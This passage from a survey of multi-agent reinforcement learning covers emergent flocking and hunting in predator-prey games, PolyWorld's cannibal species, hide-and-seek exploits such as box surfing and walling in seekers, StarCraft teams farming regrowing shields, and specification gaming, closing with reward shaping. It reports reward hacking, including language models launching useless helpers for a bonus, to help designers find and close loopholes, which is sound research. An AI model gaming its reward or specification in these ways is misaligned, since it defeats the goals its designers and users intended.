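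Beyond 2.15, the penalty no longer rises with distance, so small moves back towards the arena bring no immediate gain. The code has an optional shaping reward, off by default, that gives the runner 0.1 per unit of distance from each chaser. With this option on, a runner beyond 2.15 on both axes would earn more by moving farther from the chasers.

### Flocks without a reward for flocking

Biologists have proposed several ways a group could protect its members. According to the selfish herd hypothesis, each animal tries to keep others between itself and the predator. A group may also confuse a predator that has to pick one target among many. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012) found that this confusion was enough for prey to evolve swarming in an evolutionary model. The prey needed no reward for staying together, but the model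 assumed that predators hunt less well in a crowd.

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, dropped that assumption and let both sides learn. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, a study from July 2026, used the same rewards to find out how the groups form:

- A predator receives 1 when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1.
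- Moving forward and turning both carry small costs.
- In a walled arena, touching a wall carries a penalty of 0.1.

Each agent observes its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of the six nearest prey and six nearest predators. Mi and colleagues tested the prey in a walled square and in an open world where an agent that leaves across one edge reappears at the opposite edge. They measured the distance from each prey to the nearest other prey and the angle between their headings.

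| World | Predators | Behaviour of the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Open | present | headings aligned and distances shrank |
| Open | absent | headings aligned but distances did not shrink further |
| Walled | present or absent | prey circled inside the square |

To explain the grouping, the researchers placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at every point on the map and recorded how the trained policy would steer it. The steering changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, where the two nearest predators are equally close. The prey gathered on these boundaries and moved along them.

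In another test, the predators stood still for 100 steps, moved for 50 and then stood still again. The prey lagged behind the shifting lines while the predators moved, but returned to them within 30 seconds.

A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. A prey that flees its nearest predator keeps going until another predator is equally near, which puts it on one of the lines. Other prey reach the same line in the same way. They can then flee only along it, so they often move in the same direction. Such a group can form even if the prey ignore one another.

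### What comes from the reward, the physics and sight

Li and colleagues measured flocking by the prey's alignment and their distance to the nearest neighbour. Alignment is 1 when a prey and its nearest neighbour head the same way, 0 when they head in opposite directions and about 0.64 on average for random headings. Over 2,000 training episodes, alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82, while the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell only from 22 to 19 per cent of the largest possible distance. The prey therefore learned to move in the same direction more clearly than they learned to crowd together.

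Neither number changed when the prey trained without predators. This shows that predators matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty for contact. Without predators, the prey can only lose reward by moving, so they have no reason to move. A run with hunting predators but no penalty for the prey would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the predators' presence, but neither paper reports one.

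When the researchers removed the predators after training, the prey still aligned, so alignment is part of the learned policy and not just the result of fleeing the same predator.

The penalty for turning may help explain why prey head the same way. In Li and colleagues' simulation, an agent can turn by at most 0.05 radians per step, so it needs 63 of the episode's 100 steps to turn around. By their formula, turning around carries a total penalty of 3.1, about as much as three steps of contact with a predator. The penalty for moving forward at full power is only 0.01 per step. Prey that already head the same way therefore have a reason to stay on course, whether or not it makes them safer.

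The circling has a clearer link to the reward. In Li and colleagues' walled arena, prey gathered along the walls when touching them brought no penalty and circled when it brought the penalty of 0.1. The predators in both cases followed a fixed rule of heading for the nearest prey, so changes in how they hunted did not cause the difference. Mi and colleagues then made each prey perceive the nearest predator at the prey's own position, which removed any information about which direction to flee. The prey still circled without hitting the walls.

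Coordination also depends on what the agents can see. When Li and colleagues cut the viewing range to a third of the arena's size, alignment after training fell from 0.82 to 0.75. When Mi and colleagues retrained the prey without information about their neighbours' headings, the prey still aligned, but without relative positions they did not coordinate at all. It is unclear whether this second test also hid the predators' positions. If it did, the prey could not have known where to flee.

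Agents with limited sight can form groups even without predators. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), agents are rewarded only for finding food, which they cannot see. They can see whether a nearby agent has found some recently, and they learn to gather. Small changes to the reward also matter when it depends directly on distance. *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025) penalizes agents for straying and for crowding. They flock under both penalties, but form a disordered swarm without the crowding penalty.

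How predators hunt also affects whether prey do better in a flock. Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) studied this in an evolutionary model in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) evolved the weights of six movement rules, three for flocking and three for escape, and selected for the number of surviving prey. Prey evolved to flee individually from predators that aimed at the centre of the group. They mostly stayed in a flock when predators aimed at the nearest prey, a random one or the one farthest from the centre. Separate trials often settled on different weights, so not all the outcomes were optimal.

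Flocking can even leave prey worse off than scattering. *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting* (Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments by Hahn and colleagues in which more prey would have survived if all had fled individually. But a single prey that left the flock became an easier target in the open, so staying was an equilibrium. The prey had therefore settled on a bad optimum rather than failed to learn.

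The rules of a game can also make prey safer in groups. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes such a rule for the predator-prey games in Melting Pot, a suite for testing multi-agent learners. A predator cannot eat a prey if the prey within a radius of 3 outnumber the predators there, not counting prey that are eating an acorn. An apple gives a reward of 1, while an acorn gives 18 but takes a long time to eat, according to meltingpot-pz's *Predator Prey*, the documentation of a version by other developers. A prey therefore needs others to guard it while it eats an acorn, but the guards get no reward for this unless they get a turn to eat. Three of the four maps have five predators and eight prey, so at least six prey must stay together to be safe from all the predators at once.

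### Predators that scatter and surround

Predators can also learn group tactics from the reward for contact. In Li and colleagues' study, predators often moved into the middle of a flock to disperse it and then chased isolated prey. When a prey they were chasing joined a flock, they sometimes slowed down and gave up, much as the confusion hypothesis predicts. The rules did not make attacks less effective in a crowd, although each predator could observe only six prey at a time.

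*A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, 2021) reports two predators trapping a prey between them. A catch brought a reward of 10, split between the predators within a set distance. The prey fled according to a fixed rule and had a top speed of 0.08, while the researchers varied the predators' top speed. With five prey at the start and the smallest sharing distance, both predators were close by for 97 per cent of catches when their top speed was 0.03, and for 40 per cent when it was 0.05.

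Although splitting the reward discourages joint hunting, slow predators hunted together because they could rarely catch prey alone. Letting prey see farther had the same effect, and doubling their viewing distance from 10 to 20 made almost all catches joint in most settings. Increasing the distance within which predators shared the reward also raised the proportion of joint catches, but, as in Wolfpack, this is partly because a larger radius counts more catches as joint.

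### When the rewards themselves evolve

In these games the designer chooses how much a prey loses when a predator catches it. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, a study from July 2025, let the reward function evolve instead. Each agent inherits four weights from its parent, with random changes, and learns from the reward

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

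Here $n$ is the number of food items or prey the agent has just eaten, and $m$ is its effort as a share of the maximum. The numbers $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. Every newborn starts with an untrained network and learns by PPO. There is no penalty for dying, but agents whose weights lead them to starve or be eaten leave fewer offspring.

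Kanagawa and Doya call a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ in prey "fear" and a positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ a "social reward". Fear evolved in most prey in three of the five standard runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators, which rewarded them for approaching predators. These prey also had strong social rewards. The researchers suggest that group protection had made avoiding predators less necessary for each prey.

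One of the runs dominated by fear contained both strategies. After about 5 million steps, the prey split into two lines of descent. Most members of one line were attracted to predators and lived in larger groups. Members of the other line were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lines coexisted for several million steps, and the fearful line became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps.

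The learned behaviour is not always easy to infer from the weights. The sensors that determine $s_{\text{pred}}$ cover only a 120-degree arc in front of the prey, so a fearful prey can end the penalty by turning away from the predator, even if it doesn't escape. The study measures avoidance by how sharply prey turn when they see a predator, which doesn't distinguish between escaping and only looking away.

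Kanagawa and Doya also found that both fear and social reward became stronger when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey from more angles. When food was scarce, more prey evolved an aversion to each other, since neighbours compete for food. In a world with stationary pits instead of predators, agents evolved a positive reward weight for seeing pits, even though they lost 10 units of energy each time they fell in. Food had piled up around the pits because agents ate it more readily elsewhere, and a well-fed agent could survive several falls.

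### Rising and falling populations

If predators starve and prey breed, the numbers on each side also change. Biologists describe this with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For $X$ prey and $Y$ predators, they are

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = aX - bXY \qquad\qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = dXY - mY$$

Prey multiply at rate $a$ and die when they meet predators, while predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die at rate $m$. When prey are plentiful, predators increase until they have eaten most of the prey. The predators then starve, the prey recover and the cycle starts again. The predator population peaks a quarter of a cycle after the prey population.

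Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found such cycles in a simulation that began with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey. Only the predators learned. A predator that ate nothing died after 100 steps, and groups of predators split their catch equally. The prey bred at a fixed rate.

In the equations, the populations balance at $a/b$ predators and $m/d$ prey. The values that Yang and colleagues fitted to their two settings give these balance points:

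| Birth rate of the prey | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 17,900 | 1,640 |
| 0.01 | 24,100 | 1,270 |

Faster breeding increased the number of predators but not the number of prey. Kanagawa and Doya found the same pattern in the runs they analysed. When food for the prey grew back 50 per cent faster, the average number of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4 and that of prey fell from 375 to 342. The populations were also less stable with faster regrowth. The researchers had to discard eight of 13 runs, compared with one of six with slower regrowth, mainly because of extinctions.

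Yang and colleagues took predators trained at the lower birth rate, moved them to the higher one and switched off learning. The prey multiplied until they filled the map, and the predators could no longer form hunting groups and died out. This shows that the predators had to keep learning to cope with the change. Yang and colleagues go further and call learning the key to the cycles, but the experiment doesn't show that cycles require learning, and the Lotka–Volterra equations produce them without it.

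The paper's largest run, with two million agents, was a different experiment in which the predators could not die. The researchers alternately supplied prey that a predator could catch alone and prey that required a group. The share of predators in groups fell to almost zero after the researchers added prey that could be caught alone, and rose sharply after they added prey that required a group.

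In Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas's *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem on Large-scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), both predators and prey learned. Their populations either rose and fell in cycles or settled at steady numbers, depending on which trained networks the researchers used.

### Greedy predators that spare their prey

A predator that receives a reward only for catches may still do better by letting prey breed first. Suppose it can catch a lone prey now, or wait $k$ steps until the prey has copied itself and then catch both. Leaving aside the time that the hunt takes, waiting is better if

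$$2\gamma^k > 1$$

Waiting for further doublings does not change this condition, because two doublings are worth $4\gamma^{2k}$, the square of $2\gamma^k$. More generally, if the herd grows by a fraction $\rho$ per step, sparing prey gives a higher return when $\gamma(1+\rho) > 1$.

| Discount factor | Longest wait that pays | Value of two prey in 100 steps, compared with one now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 22 steps | 0.10 |
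| 0.99 | 68 steps | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 1.81 |

Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues tested this with a single predator, trained with a form of Q-learning. It received a reward of 10 for each catch. A prey copied itself after 100 steps if the predator was not within 10 units of it. The predator first learned to hunt prey that could not breed, and then trained with breeding prey. Episodes continued after it had caught the last prey, so a greedy predator earned no reward for the rest of the episode.

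Predators with a discount factor of 0.99 and a memory of 20 observations did best. They caught an average of 2.4 prey per episode, though each episode started with only one. According to the table, they should have caught that first prey immediately, because it would not breed for another 100 steps. The time needed to reach it may partly explain why they did not. If the chase takes more than 32 steps, the prey is then less than 68 steps from breeding, and waiting is better. However, the predator could not see how soon a prey would breed.

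Other results suggest that the predator had learned a habit of sparing the last prey. It did so even in tests where prey could not breed, and so made one fewer catch. It also delayed its first catch when breeding took up to 500 steps, far longer than any wait that would increase its return at a discount factor of 0.99. Even at 0.97, predators in the best setting averaged 1.7 catches. These averages cover only the ten best of 20 trained predators in each setting, and the researchers counted catches without discounting them. Some predators may therefore have learned a policy that happened to preserve the prey but gave them a poor discounted return.

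A rival predator makes sparing prey harder to justify. If the rival takes the spared prey with probability $h$ before it breeds, waiting is better only if $2(1-h)\gamma^k > 1$. Even without discounting, this condition fails when the rival takes the prey more than half the time. A risk of starving during the wait has the same effect.

Ritz, Ratke and colleagues nevertheless trained two independent predators that kept a herd alive. At first the predators could not hunt, and all the prey survived. They then learned to hunt well and left no prey alive, but later they kept about two of the six that the world could hold. By then they had also switched from moving constantly at full speed to mixing waiting with fast pursuit, so the prey did not survive just because the predators hunted poorly.

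The researchers suggest that a predator loses as much when its rival catches the last prey as when it does so itself. That explains why both would want the herd to survive, but not why either would leave a prey that the other could take. Sparing prey was most common when the game began with few prey and the predators could go a long time without food. When both food and time were short, the predators did not learn to spare prey.

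In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, predators with large mouths tended to evolve a negative reward weight for eating, so they lost reward when they caught prey. In one run, predators with high weights for eating and for seeing prey died out soon after the prey population collapsed. But predators could also survive without evolving restraint. Among the five runs that lasted, predator numbers grew most in the one where both weights stayed positive.

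## Documented cases of unintended collective behaviour

Evolution set the rewards in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation. PolyWorld, an artificial world from the early 1990s, had evolution but no reward function, and it is the source of an often repeated story about a species that bred children in order to eat them. Yaeger's original paper, *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994), gives a more complicated account.

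### PolyWorld and its free newborns

PolyWorld is a simulated flat plane where food grows and organisms live, each organism controlled by a small neural network. Organisms can eat, mate, fight and move, among other things. Every action uses energy, which they regain by eating. When an organism dies, its body becomes food. Two organisms reproduce if they overlap and both try to mate, and their child inherits a mixture of their genes with random changes.

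In PolyWorld, an organism's genes determine the layout of its neural network and bodily features such as size and strength. During the organism's life, Hebbian learning adjusts each connection in the network according to the activity of the two neurons it links. This rule does not use a reward, so PolyWorld is an example of evolution rather than reinforcement learning.

Selection works mainly through survival. If too few organisms are left, the program can add new ones, including offspring of the fittest so far. It bases fitness scores on eating, mating, moving, living a full life span and having energy left at death. Once a population maintains its numbers by mating, the score no longer matters. Yaeger wanted to see whether complex survival strategies would arise without anyone programming them.

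One species that kept appearing, called the "indolent cannibals", hardly moved. Its members stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. They were most common in early versions of the program, in which newborns received energy without their parents losing any.

Suppose a newborn arrives with energy $e$, and mating, killing and eating use up $c$ in total. With free births, a colony gains $e - c$ from every child it eats. An attack lowers only the victim's health and not its value as food, so killing wastes none of the meal. Yaeger then changed the rules so that both parents had to pass on part of their own energy. If they give $e$ between them, the colony loses $c$ each time. After this change, the behaviour shrank to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved poorly tended to gather. (The program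 can also guarantee a minimum amount of food in every dead body. A minimum above what the parents gave would make some of the energy free again.)

Yaeger also tested whether the colonies depended on cannibalism by removing the food that dead organisms leave behind. Species that lived this way still evolved, and he concluded that the main benefit of staying put was a ready supply of mates. If he ran this test before changing the birth rule, births that took no energy from the parents may still have helped. In his larger simulations, organisms lived for about 500 time steps on average and had their first offspring after about 100, so a newborn may have started with enough energy to mate without ever eating.

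Other species in Yaeger's PolyWorld found simple strategies that needed no free energy. In a world whose edges wrapped around, the "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and met enough food and partners by chance. The "edge runners" circled the border, where they found mates and the bodies of other runners. Neither strategy required eyesight, although Yaeger had built PolyWorld on the assumption that evolution would use it.

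The paper is a good source on the cannibals because the designer himself reports what he changed and how he tested his explanation. But he identified the species by watching them and gives no count of the runs that produced each one. He also writes that many of the early results would be hard for anyone, including him, to reproduce exactly because he kept changing the program.

### Hide-and-seek

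In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock the object so that only its own team could unlock it.

Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. In every later step, each hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. Each seeker received the opposite reward. An agent that went too far outside the 18-metre square received −10. Agents received no reward for using objects.

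Baker and colleagues expected their hide-and-seek agents to hide, chase and build forts, according to Quanta Magazine. Hiders began to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million episodes later, hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes in total, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

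"Box surfing" works because an agent can push itself along whether or not it is standing on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

OpenAI's own post about the project says that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in ways its builders did not intend. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three more examples:

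- Hiders exploited the physics of contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards.
- In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

The penalty of 10 discourages agents from running away. An agent's reward is 2 higher per step when it is hidden than when it is seen, so leaving the arena is never worthwhile if the penalty applies at every step outside. If the penalty applied only once, six steps out of sight would more than offset it. Penalizing agents for leaving does not directly stop them from pushing objects out. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for taking objects outside.

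Rewards alone would not have revealed these tricks. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. The researchers also tracked how far objects moved, but box surfing increased the movement of boxes only slightly and could easily have been missed in the statistics.

#### Trapping the seekers

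In a variant described in the paper's appendix, the seekers' only aim was to collect 50 food pellets. Each pellet collected gave every seeker a reward of 3 and every hider a reward of −3. The researchers expected the three hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders learned to push the two seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers could not move, and wall them in with boxes. If the seekers never get out, each hider avoids a loss of up to 150, which is the most that a fort around the food could save.

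The hiders also received −1 when they were too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. The researchers tried other versions of this penalty:

| When hiders pay for being near the wall | Training samples needed | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | trap the seekers, with one hider staying inside |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | trap the seekers and get out |
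| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | stay in the centre and push the seekers with a box |

The penalty changed the details of the strategy and how long it took to learn, but the hiders still trapped the seekers each time. The hiders protected the food as intended, but their method was unexpected.

In another variant, hiders earned extra reward by eating food while hidden, and each item they ate reappeared elsewhere in a central area. When this area was a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to enclose it. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. They may not have discovered how to enclose the larger area, or their eight boxes may have been too few to do so.

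The paper is a first-hand source, and its authors published the code for the environments. The main results come from three training runs. There is less evidence for the other exploits, which the paper mentions in one sentence without reporting how often they occurred. It describes box surfing both as a stage in the agents' progress and as unwanted behaviour that better environments should prevent.

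### Shooting at shields that grow back

In the StarCraft battles mentioned earlier, the reward for progress caused unintended behaviour. The researchers wanted teams to win as many battles as possible. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes a default reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning.

Some enemies belong to the Protoss, a race in the game whose units have regenerating shields. Teams also earned reward for damaging these shields. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), teams learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover and attack the units again, repeatedly.

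Suppose a team can finish off the last enemy now for a total reward of $K$, including the bonus for winning. If it waits $k$ steps, the shield grows back and is worth another $s$. Leaving aside the danger of waiting, one more round is better if

$$\gamma^k (s + K) > K$$

For a 20-step wait to increase the discounted return, the shield must be worth more than 22 per cent of $K$ with a discount factor of 0.99, or 2 per cent with a discount factor of 0.999. The condition is the same in every round, so if waiting is worthwhile once, it remains so until the episode is nearly over. Agents also risk less reward by waiting near an enemy because there is no penalty for losing their own units.

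The benchmark also offers a simpler reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Under this rule, a team gains nothing by shooting at the same shield twice, but it receives no reward until the battle ends. The designers recommend the default reward for all battles so that results are comparable.

*AI Finds A Way* refers to "our RL policies", so its account appears to come from people who trained the teams themselves, but it dates from seven years after the benchmark. It also reports that after the designers fixed the problem with shields, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

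### Sorting the cases by cause

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a similar single-agent case in *Specification gaming*. In the game Coast Runners, a boat received extra reward for hitting green blocks along a race track. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

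Their definition treats the training environment, as well as the reward function, as part of the specification. It therefore includes both bad optima and flaws in the simulated world, such as physics that lets an agent drag the box it stands on. It excludes failures of learning, in which the agents also score badly under the reward as written. The table sorts the cases above and those from earlier sections by cause.

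| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bad optimum | shooting at regrowing shields in StarCraft; firing at rivals over scarce apples in Gathering; killing in Gather; leaving the cleaning to others in Cleanup; waiting outside the map to avoid the step cost; language models that launch useless helpers for a bonus |
| Failure of learning | wolves that ran into rocks; hunters that stop hunting; agents that avoid the dragon in Dungeon Escape; many lazy agents, including the reasoner in ReMA |
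| Flaw in the simulated world | free newborns in PolyWorld; box surfing and the ramp tricks; hiders and prey that flee an arena without walls; StarCraft teams that broke the simulator |
| Unclear | attacks in Survivor; hiders that ignored the food |

The cause of an unintended behaviour suggests what to change first. If the behaviour maximises the reward, that is the reward itself. If the agents failed to learn, it is the learning algorithm or the amount of training, and if the environment is flawed, it is the rules or physics. But changing the reward can also compensate for an arena without walls or for predators that have stopped hunting.

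The effect of more training also depends on the cause of the unintended behaviour. More training corrected the wolves' behaviour, but the seekers discovered box surfing only after hundreds of millions of episodes. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A reward that seems safe with a weak learner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

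PolyWorld has no reward function with an optimum to calculate, so it does not fit the table perfectly. It belongs with the flawed worlds because newborns received energy that nobody had supplied. Yaeger's test without dead bodies suggests that staying close to possible mates was useful anyway, so the flaw explains only part of the behaviour.

### Manheim's five kinds of failure

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts failures by how the agents affect one another. He assumes that each agent maximises a metric, a number that only roughly matches its real goal. A multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could do well behaves in a way that harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. Nobody needs to intend any harm. He distinguishes five kinds:

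- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- **Coordination failure:** agents clash although their goals are compatible, for example by spending so much on securing a resource that they have little left to use it.
- **Adversarial optimization:** one agent exploits another's incomplete understanding of what it can do.
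- **Input spoofing and filtering:** one agent feeds another false data or hides true data from it.
- **Goal co-option:** one agent changes another's reward, output or data by controlling the system on which the other runs.

One of his models of accidental steering resembles the overharvesting in Harvest. Each agent $i$ contributes $x_i$, and more is better until the total passes a threshold $T$:

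$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

If ten agents contribute 5 each and the threshold is 50, the result is $a + 50$. If each then adds 1, the result drops to $a - 60$. The agents in Manheim's model share a goal and cross the threshold because they cannot see what the others contribute. Manheim gives overfishing as an example, but acknowledges that fishing groups are typically selfish as well, which makes matters worse.

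When agents in Gathering fire at each other, their behaviour fits coordination failure, because they spend time securing apples instead of picking them. Hunters that stop hunting also fail to coordinate, although they never clash. Box surfing is close to adversarial optimization. After the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers learned to surf on the unlocked boxes, which worked until the hiders learned to lock the boxes too.

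No case in the table involves false data or one agent changing another's reward. The closest thing to either is the risk of false replies in DRIVE, the reward-exchange method.

Shooting at regrowing shields does not fit clearly into any of Manheim's five kinds. The team gets more reward this way than by winning quickly, though the designers did not want this behaviour, and no other learner's actions reduce the team's reward. A single agent could make the same mistake, as the boat in Coast Runners did. The classification is therefore of little use for cases in which a badly chosen reward would mislead one agent as easily as a group.

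Manheim says his examples mostly involve two parties and larger groups may produce more specific kinds of failure. He illustrates the five kinds with simplified models and examples mostly from outside games, especially finance. In one example, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. The classification is more useful for thinking of possible failures than for estimating how common each one is.

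### Why lists of cases cannot show how common they are

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from contributors. These examples show that specification gaming can happen and that it takes many forms, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many training runs produced no such behaviour.

The definition of specification gaming also excludes agents that simply fail to learn, such as a team of hunters that does nothing. Such failures are less interesting to read about than seekers riding on boxes. Someone who knew the field only from these lists would probably overestimate how common specification gaming is compared with failure to learn.

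People also tend to leave out details that weaken a story, as they did when the wolf became a symbol of burnout. They still describe PolyWorld's parents eating their children, but rarely mention that the species also evolved when dead bodies provided no food. Hiders rarely ran away with a box, and did so only when leaving was not penalised, but a short retelling can easily make this sound like their usual behaviour.

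First-hand reports are selective too. Yaeger describes only the simulations in which a population learned to sustain itself, and says others never reached this point. Baker and colleagues report failures, such as training runs with smaller batches of data that never converged, but these attracted far less attention than the six stages of hide-and-seek.

Designers often notice a loophole during development and close it before publishing. The only trace may be an extra term in the reward function or an unexplained rule in the game. Published cases may therefore understate how often early versions of a game have loopholes, even if they exaggerate how often finished games do.

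## Testing and correcting a reward function

A designer can find some loopholes before training by working out what each term of the reward encourages. Others appear only in the behavior of trained agents, and to find them the designer must run experiments that change the rewards, the partners or the rules of the game.

### One reward taken apart

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from May 2026, describe a hunt by 20 predators for 10 prey on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. A predator catches a prey by moving onto its square and needs no help. In each step it receives

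$$r = -1 + \frac{1}{k} + 0.5\,(d - d')$$

The middle term applies only when the predator catches a prey. Here $k$ is the number of predators on the prey's square, and $d$ and $d'$ are the distances to the nearest prey before and after the step. The table shows the sum of the terms, with distance measured in moves.

| What a predator does in one step | Time | Capture | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
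| Moves away from the nearest prey | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stands still | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Moves closer | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Catches a prey alone | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Catches it with one other | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Catches it with two others | −1 | +0.33 | +0.5 | −0.17 |

Dai and colleagues included the time penalty to encourage efficiency. No predator can leave early, so the break-even rule for early exits does not apply. But the penalty encourages speed only if it stops once the last prey is gone, and the formula does not include that condition. If the penalty continues after that point, it has no effect on the best policy.

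If the penalty for each step stops when the hunt ends, it outweighs the reward for captures. The predators share the goal of a high average return across the team. A capture adds 1/20 to that average, while each extra step of hunting subtracts 1. Ignoring discounting, finishing one step sooner is worth as much as 20 captures, which is more than the 10 prey available.

The capture reward gives the predators conflicting incentives. When a second predator joins a lone captor, the captor's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, and the newcomer gets the other 0.5. In general, a predator that joins $k$ others gains $1/(k+1)$, and the others lose the same amount in total, so the team's average reward doesn't change. A selfish predator would therefore join other predators' captures but try to keep them out of its own.

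The learners in this study are only partly cooperative. Each predator learns from comparisons between pairs of runs, which reflect its own rewards and those of its one or two neighbours in a fixed chain. If it takes half a capture from a predator that isn't its neighbour, the comparison includes its gain but not the other predator's loss. Results improved when the comparisons covered more of the chain, which fits this account, although wider comparisons also carry other useful information.

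The distance term rewards a predator for approaching prey, whether or not a capture follows. Twenty predators can all earn this reward by approaching the same prey, so the term gives them no reason to spread out. It can also penalize a predator for another predator's capture. If another predator catches the nearest prey and the next one is four moves further away, the formula deducts 2 from a predator that stood still.

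### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping is a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher closer to the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, the extra rewards add up to

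$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. A path of $T$ steps leaves $\gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$. The first term disappears if the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode. In an endless game, it approaches 0 as $T$ grows, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

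Only $-\Phi_0$ remains, and it depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This holds even when the game involves chance, because the terms cancel along every path the game might take. Urgun and Gungor (2026) recount in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that Ng, Harada and Russell established this result in 1999.

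Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to shoot repeatedly at regrowing shields in StarCraft. The incentive exists because the default reward adds points for damage but subtracts none when a shield recovers. If the potential is the negative of the enemies' total remaining health and shields, a recovering shield lowers it, and the team loses as much reward as it will gain by shooting the shield down again.

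A designer can test a reward function without training any agents by looking for a loop that returns the game to the same state and earns extra reward on the way. If there is one, agents may learn to repeat it.

### What changes with several agents

The same cancellation occurs for one agent in a group if the other agents' policies stay fixed. Shaping changes the return of each of the agent's policies by the same amount, so a change of policy that didn't increase its return before shaping still doesn't. Urgun and Gungor credit Devlin and Kudenko (2011) with the general result that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game.

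Potential-based shaping therefore cannot correct a reward function that makes bad behaviour optimal. In Gathering, agents that profit from firing at each other over scarce apples would profit just as much with any potential added. The method helps agents that fail to find a good policy the rewards already favour.

Preserving the equilibria also does not determine which one the agents will reach. For a Q-learner, adding the shaping term has the same effect as starting each estimate at the potential of its state instead of at 0. The two sets of estimates differ by $\Phi(s)$ at first, and every update keeps that difference. The potential is therefore an initial guess about the value of each state, which can greatly affect the outcome when other agents are learning too.

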